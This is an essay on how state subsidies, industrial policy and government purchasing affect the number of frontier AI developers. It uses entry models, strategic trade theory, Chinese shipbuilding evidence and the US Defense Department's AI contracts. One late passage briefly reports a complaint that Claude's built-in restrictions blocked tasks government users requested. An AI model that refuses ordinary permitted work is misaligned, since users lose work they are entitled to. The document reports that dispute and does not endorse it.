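# Industrial policy and public procurement favoring a few national AI champions

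## What it means for a state to favor a few AI developers

A government can change how many companies build the most capable AI systems by paying part of a company's bills, supplying it with computing power, finding land for its data centers, buying its products, taking shares in it, or promising to repay its lenders if it fails. These *soft levers* change who can afford to compete without requiring a license or banning anyone from developing AI. When a state uses them to favor one firm over its domestic rivals because it wants a strong home supplier, that firm is a *national champion*. Mistral, which trains language models, is France's best-known example.

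### What a frontier developer buys

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A *frontier developer* is an organization that trains models at or near that level. The definition is relative, so a company can drop out if its rivals' models improve and its own don't. It also needs a cutoff for "near". Few developers qualify if their best model must trail the leader by less than three months, and more qualify if the limit is a year. A *developer count* therefore means little without a stated cutoff and a statement of whether it covers one country or the world.

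Researchers at an AI developer test ideas in many small training runs, settle on a design, and train a large model on text, code and other data. The developer then sells access to the model. Producing each answer for a customer, which the industry calls inference, takes additional computing power.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware and finances, used press reports to break down the 2025 spending of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Computing power ("compute") took about 70 percent of the roughly $9.7 billion total, with $4.1 billion going to research and training and $2.7 billion to inference. The other $2.9 billion went to staff and everything else. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) that compute costs rose nearly fourfold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

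Most of that money is rent, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and lease the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Analysts measure this capacity in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million, and that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers, had about 600,000. The world had around 20 million by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's chips needed 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Developers therefore care a lot about sites, grid connections and permits, which governments strongly influence.

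Staff cost less than compute but are still a large expense. They accounted for about 23 percent of spending at Z.ai and 15 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Data is harder to price. In *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, Marty and Warin (2025) rank data and compute ahead of talent or clever design as the two inputs that determine who can compete.

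### Why the field stays small

The cost of creating a model does not depend on how many people use it. If development costs *F* and answering each query costs *c*, a developer that answers *q* queries pays an average of *F*/*q* + *c* per query. If *F* is $4 billion, a developer with 40 billion queries has to recover 10 cents of development cost on each, while one with 4 billion has to recover a dollar. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) concluded from this cost structure that the industry tends strongly toward natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

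That account treated running costs as low, which is no longer quite right. Anthropic's inference bill for 2025 came to 60 percent of its revenue, so serving a model costs much more than copying software. But fixed costs have kept growing. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, observed that only a few companies could still afford to train at such prices.

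User data may also concentrate the industry. In the mathematical model of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a developer with more users collects more data, which improves its product and attracts more users. The model predicts that the industry tips toward a single firm once this feedback is strong enough relative to how fast old data lose value. A rule requiring developers to share data would weaken the feedback.

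Followers may be able to spend less than leaders. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final runs behind released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments, and a competitor who learns from the leader which ideas work could skip many of them. If so, a follower should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share was indeed larger, at about 23 percent, but Z.ai's was 12 percent, close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Marty and Warin draw a similar lesson from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose efficient models narrowed the gap with American firms in early 2025. They conclude that efficiency lowers the barrier somewhat but leaves most of it in place.

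Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, disputes how narrow the field is. Akimitsu scored each layer of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Usage of frontier models scored about 1,150, equivalent to eight or nine firms of equal size. Advanced chip packaging scored 8,100, and the machines that print leading-edge chips scored the full 10,000. Usage shares show who serves customers today, not who can pay for the next generation of models. Still, any government considering a champion faces the risk that even a well-funded developer buys from suppliers with almost no competitors, and most of those suppliers are abroad.

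### "AI industrial policy" and its stated aims

Industrial policy is a state's effort to build up chosen sectors. The United States practiced it in technology long before the current interest in AI. *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?*, by Kak and West, describes direct federal investment in research from the 1950s through the 1980s, much of it in semiconductors. In the 1990s the Clinton administration used trade policy and light regulation to promote the same industry. Direct spending returned in the 2020s, most visibly with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States. Even then, officials avoided endorsing national champions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, said in April 2023 that the strategy meant long-term investment and "not picking winners and losers."

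Kak and West wrote their essay for *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. The collection covers American, European, British, Indian, Emirati and South African policies under the label "AI industrial policy." The institute used the term for investment, regulatory and spending strategies that aim to shape a nation's strength in AI, and that in practice mostly promote it. This definition is broad enough to include antitrust enforcement. The editors also noticed that governments outside the United States were often more comfortable with the idea of a national champion. In Britain, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI safety taskforce, had asked whether the country should buy the AI laboratory DeepMind back from Google.

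American reluctance has since faded. Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, documents how the Trump administration reduces investors' risk in data centers, opens foreign markets for American AI infrastructure and acquires shares in firms along the AI supply chain. By June 2026, the US and Chinese governments were both reportedly considering taking stakes in national AI champions, as Zhang (2026) noted in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*.

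Governments justify these policies on grounds of growth, national security and sovereignty. *Sovereign AI* means models or computing capacity that a state wants under domestic control, and the phrase now covers a good deal of public spending. The number of developers is seldom one of the aims. Specialists in competition policy come closest to treating it as one. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) lists government purchasing and infrastructure among the tools that could keep the American market diverse. But the number of developers mostly changes as a side effect of policies that officials chose for other reasons.

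### Who receives support, and in what form

A state can support a specific company, for example by buying shares in one AI developer. It can instead offer support to everyone who meets published criteria, as with a tax credit. Or it can set up shared computing resources. India's public computing facility AIRAWAT rents capacity to start-ups at a discount, and the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot gives researchers access to government supercomputers and to resources that companies donate.

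A program that is legally open to all firms can still favor a few. A subsidy for "any firm" with 100,000 advanced chips may have only one eligible applicant. Shared infrastructure can also lead researchers back to the incumbents. The AI Now Institute's editors made this complaint about the NAIRR pilot, because the companies that donate cloud time to it already dominate the market. So it helps to ask which firms could realistically benefit from a program.

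The instruments also enter a developer's accounts in different places.

| Instrument | What the state provides | What changes for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Cash that the firm need not repay | Lower net cost of research, staff or equipment |
| Computing power | Chips or cloud time, free or below the market price | Lower compute cost, usually for research and training |
| Land and permits | Sites, grid connections, faster approvals | Lower data-center cost or rent, and earlier capacity |
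| Purchasing | Contracts for models and services | Higher revenue |
| Equity | Capital in exchange for shares | No direct change in cost or revenue; more money to cover losses and investment |
| Guarantees | A promise to cover losses if a borrower or tenant cannot pay, also called a *backstop* | Lower interest or rent |

Free training compute reduces *F*, the fixed cost, and can decide whether a firm enters the field. Cheap inference reduces *c* and helps a firm that already has customers to undercut its competitors. A purchasing contract is worth little to a company that has nothing to sell yet. With a guarantee, the state may pay nothing for years and then a great deal at once. Guarantees resemble what the AI Now Institute's editors, writing about other programs such as India's public data platforms, call the "de-risking state", in which the government sets up a market that is lucrative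 for private firms and carries most of the risk itself.

### Two opposing effects on the number of developers

Suppose a government gives one of its three frontier developers a large supply of cheap compute. The favored firm can use the savings to lower its prices and outbid the other two for researchers. If one of those rivals can no longer cover its fixed costs, it merges, closes or settles for smaller models, and the country has one fewer frontier developer as a result of the support.

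The same program could also add a developer. The compute might save a favored firm that was about to give up. Or two foreign governments, worried about depending on the program's winner, might each fund a developer of their own. *Reactive entry* occurs when one state funds a developer because of what another state or its firms did. If one developer exits at home and two enter abroad, the number of developers falls from three to two at home but rises by one worldwide. Whether the removals outweigh the additions is the central question about these policies. Economists can use models of entry to state the exact conditions under which they do, but the answer in any real case depends on two things that are hard to observe.

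The *marginal developer* is the firm whose survival would depend on a slight change in support. *Additionality* is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the state. If a company receives $500 million in public money and would otherwise have raised $400 million of it from investors, the state has added $100 million in funding. If the company would have survived either way, the state has not increased the number of developers, however much it spent.

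A billion-dollar grant would hardly decide whether one of the richest AI developers exists. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the time of its October 2026 prospectus, according to *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026). Its infrastructure contracts total $630 billion according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and about $800 billion according to Parekh. In a country with little private capital for AI, the same grant might decide whether a developer exists, though money alone does not guarantee success. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) names Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom among the countries that have struggled to field competitive AI products despite substantial public and private investment.

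The number of developers matters because having many creates different risks from having few. With many rivals, a developer that delays a release for more safety testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Gertz and Kilcrease add that governments find it harder to control access to powerful models and to agree on common safety practices. With very few, power is concentrated in the remaining companies or in the state that directs them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project of the United States and its allies that could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, and acknowledges that this would concentrate power. A sole supplier can also become too big to fail, which leaves the government much less able to impose conditions on it. Corrigan worries that a handful of developers building nearly identical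 systems will share the same vulnerabilities and blind spots. Chatham House, in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...* (2026), expects the spread of developers across more countries to bring new ideas and reduce dependence on a few countries, but warns that states determined to be self-reliant may end up with AI systems that do not work together.

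## How selective subsidies change the number of firms

A market can hold only as many firms as can recover their fixed costs from the customers they share. Economists express this idea in a model of entry that is too simple to forecast the AI industry but shows why some subsidies raise the number of firms and others reduce it.

### A market with room for four firms

Suppose *n* identical firms sell the same product, for example answers to queries. Each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales *Q* rise, so that the price equals *a* − *bQ*. Economists call this Cournot competition. Serving one more unit costs *c*. A firm that sells *q* units earns (*a* − *bQ* − *c*)*q*, and it does best when its margin on each unit equals *bq*. All *n* firms sell the same amount, so *Q* = *nq* and *q* = (*a* − *c*)/(*b*(*n* + 1)). Each firm's profit before fixed costs is the margin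 times the quantity:

(*a* − *c*)² / (*b*(*n* + 1)²)

Firms enter until one more entrant would push this profit below the fixed cost *F*. For an AI developer, *F* is again the cost of developing a model, and *c* is the cost of answering a query.

Let *a* − *c* = 10, *b* = 1 and *F* = 4. Each firm then earns 100/(*n* + 1)². Four firms earn 4 each, which just covers *F*. A fifth would reduce each firm's earnings to 2.78, less than *F*, so it stays out.

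| Support | Profit of an ordinary firm | Fixed cost it must cover | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100/(*n* + 1)² | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed cost halved for every firm | 100/(*n* + 1)² | 2 | 6 |
| Unit cost cut by 2 for every firm | 144/(*n* + 1)² | 4 | 5 |
| Grant toward the fixed cost of one firm that would have entered anyway | 100/(*n* + 1)² | 4 | 4 |
| Unit cost cut by 2 for one firm | 64/(*n* + 1)² | 4 | 3 |

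A grant toward one firm's fixed cost does not change the price it charges or the customers it serves, because a fixed cost does not affect how much a firm sells. The firm's owners keep the money.

A lower unit cost does lead the favored firm to sell more, which lowers the market price. Each rival now sells 8/(*n* + 1) units instead of 10/(*n* + 1). With four firms, the rivals would earn only 2.56 each, so one of them leaves, and the remaining two then earn exactly 4 each. In general, cutting one firm's unit cost by *d* leaves 4 − *d*/2 firms, so a cut of 6 leaves only the favored firm.

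Customers would see no change in price, because total sales are 8 units both before the subsidy (four firms selling 2 each) and after it (one selling 4 and two selling 2). If the state pays the favored firm 2 per unit, it spends 8, and the firm's profit after fixed costs rises from 0 to 12. The increase in profit exceeds the subsidy by 4, which is the fixed cost that the departed firm no longer pays. The exit is a saving in the model because having another independent supplier has no value in it.

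These results are stark because the firms start out exactly at break-even. If *F* were 3, the market would still hold four firms, but each would earn 1 after fixed costs, and a unit-cost cut of 1 for one firm would drive nobody out. A selective grant can also add a firm if its rivals earn more than they need to break even. Suppose three firms have fixed costs of 3.5 and a fourth, less efficient at research, has fixed costs of 4.2. The fourth stays out because it would earn only 4 before fixed costs. A grant of 0.2 brings it in, and the other three stay because earning 4 still covers their fixed costs. The fourth firm is the marginal developer here, and the grant has full additionality.

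### A foreign state pays for one more entrant

If the four firms serve a world market and a foreign government pays the entire fixed cost of a fifth firm, each of the five earns 2.78 before fixed costs.

The foreign state adds a firm only if the original four firms' costs are sunk, meaning they have already spent their 4 and cannot get it back. All four then stay, because a profit of 2.78 is better than nothing, and the world has five firms. If they have yet to pay, one drops out because 2.78 is less than 4. The state-funded firm takes its place, and the world still has four firms.

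An AI developer funded by a foreign government may add to the number of developers for one model generation and displace a competitor in the next. Existing developers can't recover what they spent on their current models, so they will keep selling them at any price above the cost of running them. But they must then decide whether to fund the next model, which usually costs more. Long contracts for data-center capacity would delay that displacement, because a developer that must pay for computing power whether or not it uses it saves less by quitting. If the entrant's government stops paying after one generation, the entrant must also cover the fixed cost of its next model out of revenue.

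### Where AI departs from the model

The model's most serious omission is that it treats *F* as given, when AI developers choose it. A company that spends more on training can offer a better AI model and take customers from its rivals, so they have to match its spending or fall behind. The economist John Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), and used it to explain why some industries stay concentrated however large they grow. In the example, a market four times as large (*b* = 0.25) would hold nine firms if *F* stayed at 4, but only four, as before, if the firms outspent one another until *F* reached 16.

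This weakens the case for broad subsidies as a way to add developers. If a government pays half of every developer's training bill and each responds by doubling its training run, each still has to cover 4 from its own revenue, and the fifth and sixth firms never enter the market. It also undermines the result that a grant to a single firm is harmless. A developer that spends the grant on a larger training run rather than dividends can draw customers away from its rivals and push the weakest of them out.

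The model also assumes that firms can buy as much computing power as they like at a constant cost. Gertz and Kilcrease expect demand for AI chips to exceed supply in the near term, so subsidized buyers would bid against everyone else for the same chips. Subsidizing one firm's compute would then raise its rivals' costs as well as lower its own. Part of a general subsidy would go to chip suppliers. Nvidia's gross margin was already 75 percent in its 2025 fiscal year.

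A subsidized champion is less likely to drive out other firms when their products differ. AI companies sell to businesses, consumers and governments, and some use their models mainly inside their own products. A state-backed chatbot for consumers takes few customers from a developer that sells coding tools to banks. If some buyers will only accept a domestic supplier, their country's champion can serve customers whom existing foreign firms would never have reached, without forcing any of those firms out of the market.

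Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can lower both *F* and revenue. Several hosting companies can offer the same open model, and competition among them drives its price toward the cost of running it. A developer that charges for a model of similar quality then struggles to recover its training costs. But a newcomer can avoid some of those costs by starting from the open model. Which effect is larger depends on how many customers will accept a cheaper model that isn't the best, which Gertz and Kilcrease regard as one of the main uncertainties in the market.

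Investors can magnify the effect of a small grant, because they may read the government's choice as a sign of quality or as a hint that the state would not let the firm fail. The model leaves this out by assuming that every firm that expects to break even can raise the money. A grant covering a tenth of the cost of a training run might bring in the other nine tenths, while the firms that the government passed over find capital harder to raise. A selective grant can therefore reduce the number of firms even if the recipient would have entered without it.

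### Why both states may subsidize

A government that cares about its own firms' profits may want a foreign rival to leave the market. Strategic trade theory, which James Brander and Barbara Spencer developed in the early 1980s, shows when a subsidy can drive the rival out and still leave the country richer. Spencer and Brander (2008) illustrate this in *Strategic Trade Policy* with a stylized contest between Boeing and Airbus, using invented numbers rather than estimates of the real aircraft subsidies.

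Boeing and Airbus can each build a new type of airliner for sale in a third country. A company that has the market to itself earns 50. If both enter, each loses 5. Without government involvement, either one might end up with the market. Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 6 if it enters. Airbus then earns 1 if Boeing enters and 56 if Boeing does not, so it enters either way. Boeing can see this and stays out. Europe pays 6 and Airbus earns 56, so Europe gains 50 if Boeing would otherwise have had the market. The promise has to be credible, because Boeing would ignore a subsidy it expected Europe to withdraw.

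The subsidy in this example changes the producer's nationality, but there is only one producer with or without it. If the United States also pays Boeing to enter, both firms build the plane in a market that can support only one, and both countries lose money.

Spencer and Brander then change the example so that both firms are profitable from the start, each earning 25. If only one country subsidizes exports, it ends up with 35 after paying for the subsidy, and the other gets 5. If both subsidize, each gets 10. Each government does better by subsidizing, whatever the other does, so the theory predicts that both will subsidize, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual remedy is a treaty that limits subsidies.

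The same result follows from the demand curve used above, with *a* − *c* = 10, *b* = 1 and one firm in each country. Without subsidies, each firm earns 11.1 before fixed costs. A government acting alone does best with a subsidy of 2.5 per unit, which commits its firm to the output it would choose if it could move first. Its country then nets 12.5, while the foreign firm's earnings fall to 6.25, which may drive it out of the market. If both governments choose their best response, each pays 2 per unit and each country nets only 8, but each firm earns 16 including the subsidy. With a fixed cost between 11.1 and 16, the market would support only one firm without subsidies but supports two when both governments subsidize. Competing subsidies can therefore sustain developers that the market alone would not.

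An earlier version of the theory is closer to AI because it deals with research. In Spencer and Brander's *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, governments commit to subsidies before firms choose their research spending and then their output. The subsidy lets a firm credibly commit to more research, and its foreign rival cuts back on both research and exports. The rival might stay in business, but an AI company that cuts its research can fall behind the frontier. Here too, each country gains by subsidizing, but when both do, they end up worse off than if they had agreed to stop.

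The argument depends on how firms compete. If they compete by setting prices, the best policy is usually to tax exports, because a tax encourages both firms to keep prices high. AI has elements of both price and quantity competition. While computing power is scarce, capacity limits how much a developer can sell, so the Cournot model, in which firms choose quantities, is reasonable. If capacity were plentiful, price competition would matter more.

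There must also be profits worth capturing. Gertz and Kilcrease name three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as leaders in the most capable models, and the theory requires a small field like this. But they also find the route to profit much clearer for chip companies than for model developers. A government that subsidizes a developer to capture future profits is betting that those profits will exist. A government that wants a domestic supplier for security reasons may subsidize one anyway, so the prediction of mutual subsidies can hold even if the profits never appear.

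### Evidence from Chinese industry

Statistical research on industrial policy used to consist mostly of correlations, which made it hard to tell whether support helped firms or went to firms that were already doing well. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) review newer studies with better methods and find that the results are, on the whole, more favorable to industrial policy. This is a reason to take seriously the idea that AI subsidies could build capable firms, but it doesn't settle how many firms would be left, since a policy can raise an industry's output while its weaker firms disappear.

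China's shipbuilding drive is an unusually direct test of entry subsidies. From 2006 the government lowered the cost of entry by giving shipyards cheap coastal land and quick licensing. It also provided cheap steel, export credit and low-interest loans. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) used data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014 to model how firms enter, invest, produce and leave. They could not observe the subsidies, so they inferred them from changes in the yards' estimated costs, then simulated the industry with and without the subsidies.

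They estimate that the subsidies totaled 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) from 2006 to 2013, of which 431 billion went to entry. In the simulation, 143 Chinese yards entered with the subsidies and 64 without them. So the subsidies accounted for a little over half of the entry, at a cost of more than 5 billion yuan in entry subsidies for each extra yard. They also reduced the number of yards that closed in the simulation from 43 to 38.

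Many of the newcomers were weak. Only 49 percent of the entry subsidies went to firms more efficient than the median, compared with 82 percent of the production subsidies. Yards that had entered since 2005 were idle more often than older ones, and the number of active Chinese yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020. To measure value for money, Barwick and colleagues divided the long-run gain in Chinese shipbuilders' profits by the amount the state spent. Entry subsidies alone returned 32 percent, production subsidies 50 percent and investment subsidies 74 percent. All three together returned 18 percent, because each made it easier for inefficient yards to survive on the other two.

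China's share of the world market rose by 42 percent, and about 70 percent of its extra output replaced production at Japanese and South Korean shipyards. Few of those yards closed, and the ones that did had accounted for 1.6 percent of world production. This looks like the sunk-cost case in the entry model, in which firms that have already built docks accept lower profits and stay. A frontier AI developer is less protected from exit because its most important asset, its latest model, loses value much faster than a dock.

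Shipbuilding is a poor guide to how many AI developers a subsidy would create. The study covers 420 yards in three countries, while only a handful of companies can pay for a frontier training run. The technology for basic cargo ships is decades old, and the researchers found no sign that yards' costs fell as they or the industry gained experience. AI developers still learn a great deal from their own and one another's experiments. The count of yards also includes weak ones, whereas an AI company far behind the leaders would not count as a frontier developer. The most transferable finding is that cheap entry draws in firms that cannot compete without help, so a count taken while subsidies are being paid will exaggerate the lasting effect.

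There is also little support for the strategic-trade rationale in shipbuilding. When Barwick and colleagues recalculated the returns assuming that no yard could influence prices, the overall figure fell only from 18 to 14 percent, because there were few monopoly-style profits to capture. AI is more concentrated, so we can infer little about it from this result.

Spreading support across firms, as China also does in AI, may have benefits beyond the number of entrants. In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) studied medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, excluding foreign-owned and majority state-owned firms. They measured how evenly subsidies, tax breaks and cheap loans were spread within each industry and city, and compared this with changes in productivity (output from given labor, capital and materials). They excluded a firm's own support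 when measuring the spread around it, to avoid confusing cause and effect.

Productivity was about 4 percent higher when subsidies were spread perfectly evenly than when they were completely concentrated. The difference was 9 to 10 percent for tax breaks and 6 to 8 percent for cheap loans. For subsidies, the link was about three times as strong when the calculation gave more weight to support for younger firms. Giving more weight to larger firms did not strengthen it in this way. The study's theory is that firms avoid competing by moving into different lines of business, and that support available to all firms in one sector draws them back into competition, where they have to innovate. A tax break for one firm would not change that choice. The entry model leads to a similar conclusion about a grant to one firm, but through a different mechanism.

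These are associations within firms over time, and something else about a city could have produced both evenly spread subsidies and rising productivity. The study also measures productivity rather than survival, so it cannot show whether evenly spread support leaves more firms in business. Its findings are hard to apply to frontier AI because of scale. Ten furniture makers can each do something useful with a tenth of the budget, but ten AI developers that share the computing power for one frontier training run may all end up with models well behind the leaders. Corrigan, who wants a more competitive American AI market, notes that competition encourages innovation only up to a point, after which thin profits leave firms with too little to invest. Evenly spread support seems better suited to smaller models, applications and early research than to the largest training runs.

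The alternative is to concentrate the money on the best firms, which requires officials to recognize them. China tried this in shipbuilding after 2013 with a "White List" of yards that received priority for subsidies and bank loans. Barwick and colleagues compared the 56 listed yards in their data with the 56 that their model ranked as most profitable, and only 31 appeared on both lists. The government had favored state-owned yards. Subsidies restricted to the model's top 56 would have returned 71 percent, compared with 37 percent for subsidies to all firms.

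Shipbuilding was probably not an isolated failure. Marginal Revolution's *Some doubts about Chinese industrial policy* (2023) describes a study by Lee Branstetter and coauthors that covered nonfinancial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2007 to 2018. Subsidies tended to go to the less productive companies, and the recipients' productivity then appeared to grow more slowly. A ministry choosing an AI champion has better information in one respect, because it can compare the candidates' models on public tests, but it cannot learn from those tests which developer would fail without the money.

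## Government purchasing of frontier AI

Governments also choose among AI developers when they buy models for their own use. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, reached agreements with four developers in 2025 and expelled one of them the next year.

### From requirement to renewal

The wording of an agency's requirements can determine which developers are eligible for a contract. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, meaning a model that seldom declines a request. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write a right to "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary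 Judgment* (2026). A developer that restricts military uses of its models does not meet that requirement, however good the models are.

The agency then picks a contract vehicle, the legal form of the deal. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction" for a prototype, which is exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules. If companies competed for the prototype and the winner's version works, the department can buy the finished product from that company without another competition, even if the first award was small and the second is large.

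Security accreditation is probably the hardest step for a newcomer. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for the clearance that allows a company to support Top Secret work. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor a company for this clearance. Unclassified work requires authorization under FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, and a rating on the Defense Department's own scale of "impact levels." Anthropic obtained FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, the top tier for unclassified information, in June 2025. A developer pays for most of this before it earns any government revenue, and a small company doesn't pay much less than a large one.

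A new AI vendor can reach government customers faster by offering its model through a cloud company or contractor that already has the required approvals. Anthropic's government models reached the Defense Department this way. The vendor then depends on its partner for access to the customer. Accreditation is also ongoing, because the department and the cloud providers test each new model before anyone can use it in operations.

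Award announcements usually give the most that the government may pay. For OpenAI's $200 million agreement, the Defense Department committed just under $2 million at signing, according to its notice. The rest depended on later decisions, so a developer could not safely plan a training run around it.

Deploying a model makes it harder to replace, because engineers connect it to databases and other software, adjust their instructions to how it responds, and train staff to use it. In early March 2026 the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which gives a rough measure of how long replacement takes. Fortune (2026) reported in June that at least two-thirds of the department's AI workflows had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites Emil Michael, the department's technology chief,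 as saying that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September 10. The switch therefore took more than six months, even with an order from the department's leadership and large rivals ready to supply replacements.

Switching developers is easier where people only chat with a model. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work, offered no way to build agents or to use the models inside an email inbox. Changing developers there mostly means picking another name from a menu. Switching will become harder if agencies start to run agents through such portals.

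When a contract comes up for renewal, the incumbent already has approvals, working connections to the agency's systems and trained users. If switching would cost the agency *S* and a rival offers an equally good model at price *p*, the incumbent can charge almost *p* + *S* and keep the contract. To win, the rival has to be better or cheaper by at least *S*, and it must pay for its own accreditation before it can bid.

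### The awards to four rivals

*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Defense Department had chosen Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. A lawsuit described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) made the contracts public. Each company agreed to build prototypes for up to $200 million, with uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting." The department later amended the agreements, and the prototypes became the basis of tools on its classified networks.

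The four firms' positions have since diverged. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic in March 2026, and OpenAI gained a deployment on classified networks. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Google therefore had more than eight months to get users accustomed to Gemini before its two remaining rivals arrived.

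Civilian agencies buy much of their software through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for the whole federal government. In August and September 2025, GSA announced several nearly free offers from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 per agency, Google 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. OpenAI's one-year offer ended in August 2026, while xAI's lasts until March 2027. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and GSA suspended them on its own AI platform the same day.

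Under these offers, the developer subsidizes the government instead of the other way around. Each query costs the developer money, and 47 cents does not cover many queries. The developer presumably hopes that agencies will come to rely on its model and later renew at a normal price. A company with billions in revenue can afford to take losses until then, but a start-up probably can't. The offers save taxpayers money in 2025 but may leave agencies with fewer suppliers to choose from in 2028.

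### How much the contracts matter to the developers

Anthropic's award ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year. It quickly became less important as the company grew. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025, just before the award. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. The table assumes the department pays the full ceiling over two years.

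| Developer and period | Revenue at an annual rate | Share that $100 million would represent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | 4.3 percent |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.15 percent |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | 0.2 percent |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earned the entire $200 million in about 26 hours. Neither company is a marginal developer, and even in 2025, $100 million a year was about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which would hardly have determined whether it survived. The same amount would triple the revenue of a developer earning $50 million a year, so defense contracts may matter more to a smaller national champion, such as Mistral in France.

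The ceilings leave out indirect sales. Contractors such as Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for the military, build AI models into what they sell to agencies, and the models' developers receive some of the money. These sales became much more visible when the government tried to stop them.

### The exclusion of Anthropic

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce the terms technically.

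In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions before Claude could join GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Hegseth held that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military decisions. The department also complained that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, as *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. The district court attributed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model.

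On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company.

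Anthropic rents most of its computing power from cloud companies that also sell to the military. If those companies had applied the ban in Hegseth's announcement literally, Anthropic could have lost the hardware it needs to train and run its models. That would have threatened its survival much more than losing a $200 million contract.

The department relied on two laws. Under section 3252 of the military code, the secretary can exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached conflicting results.

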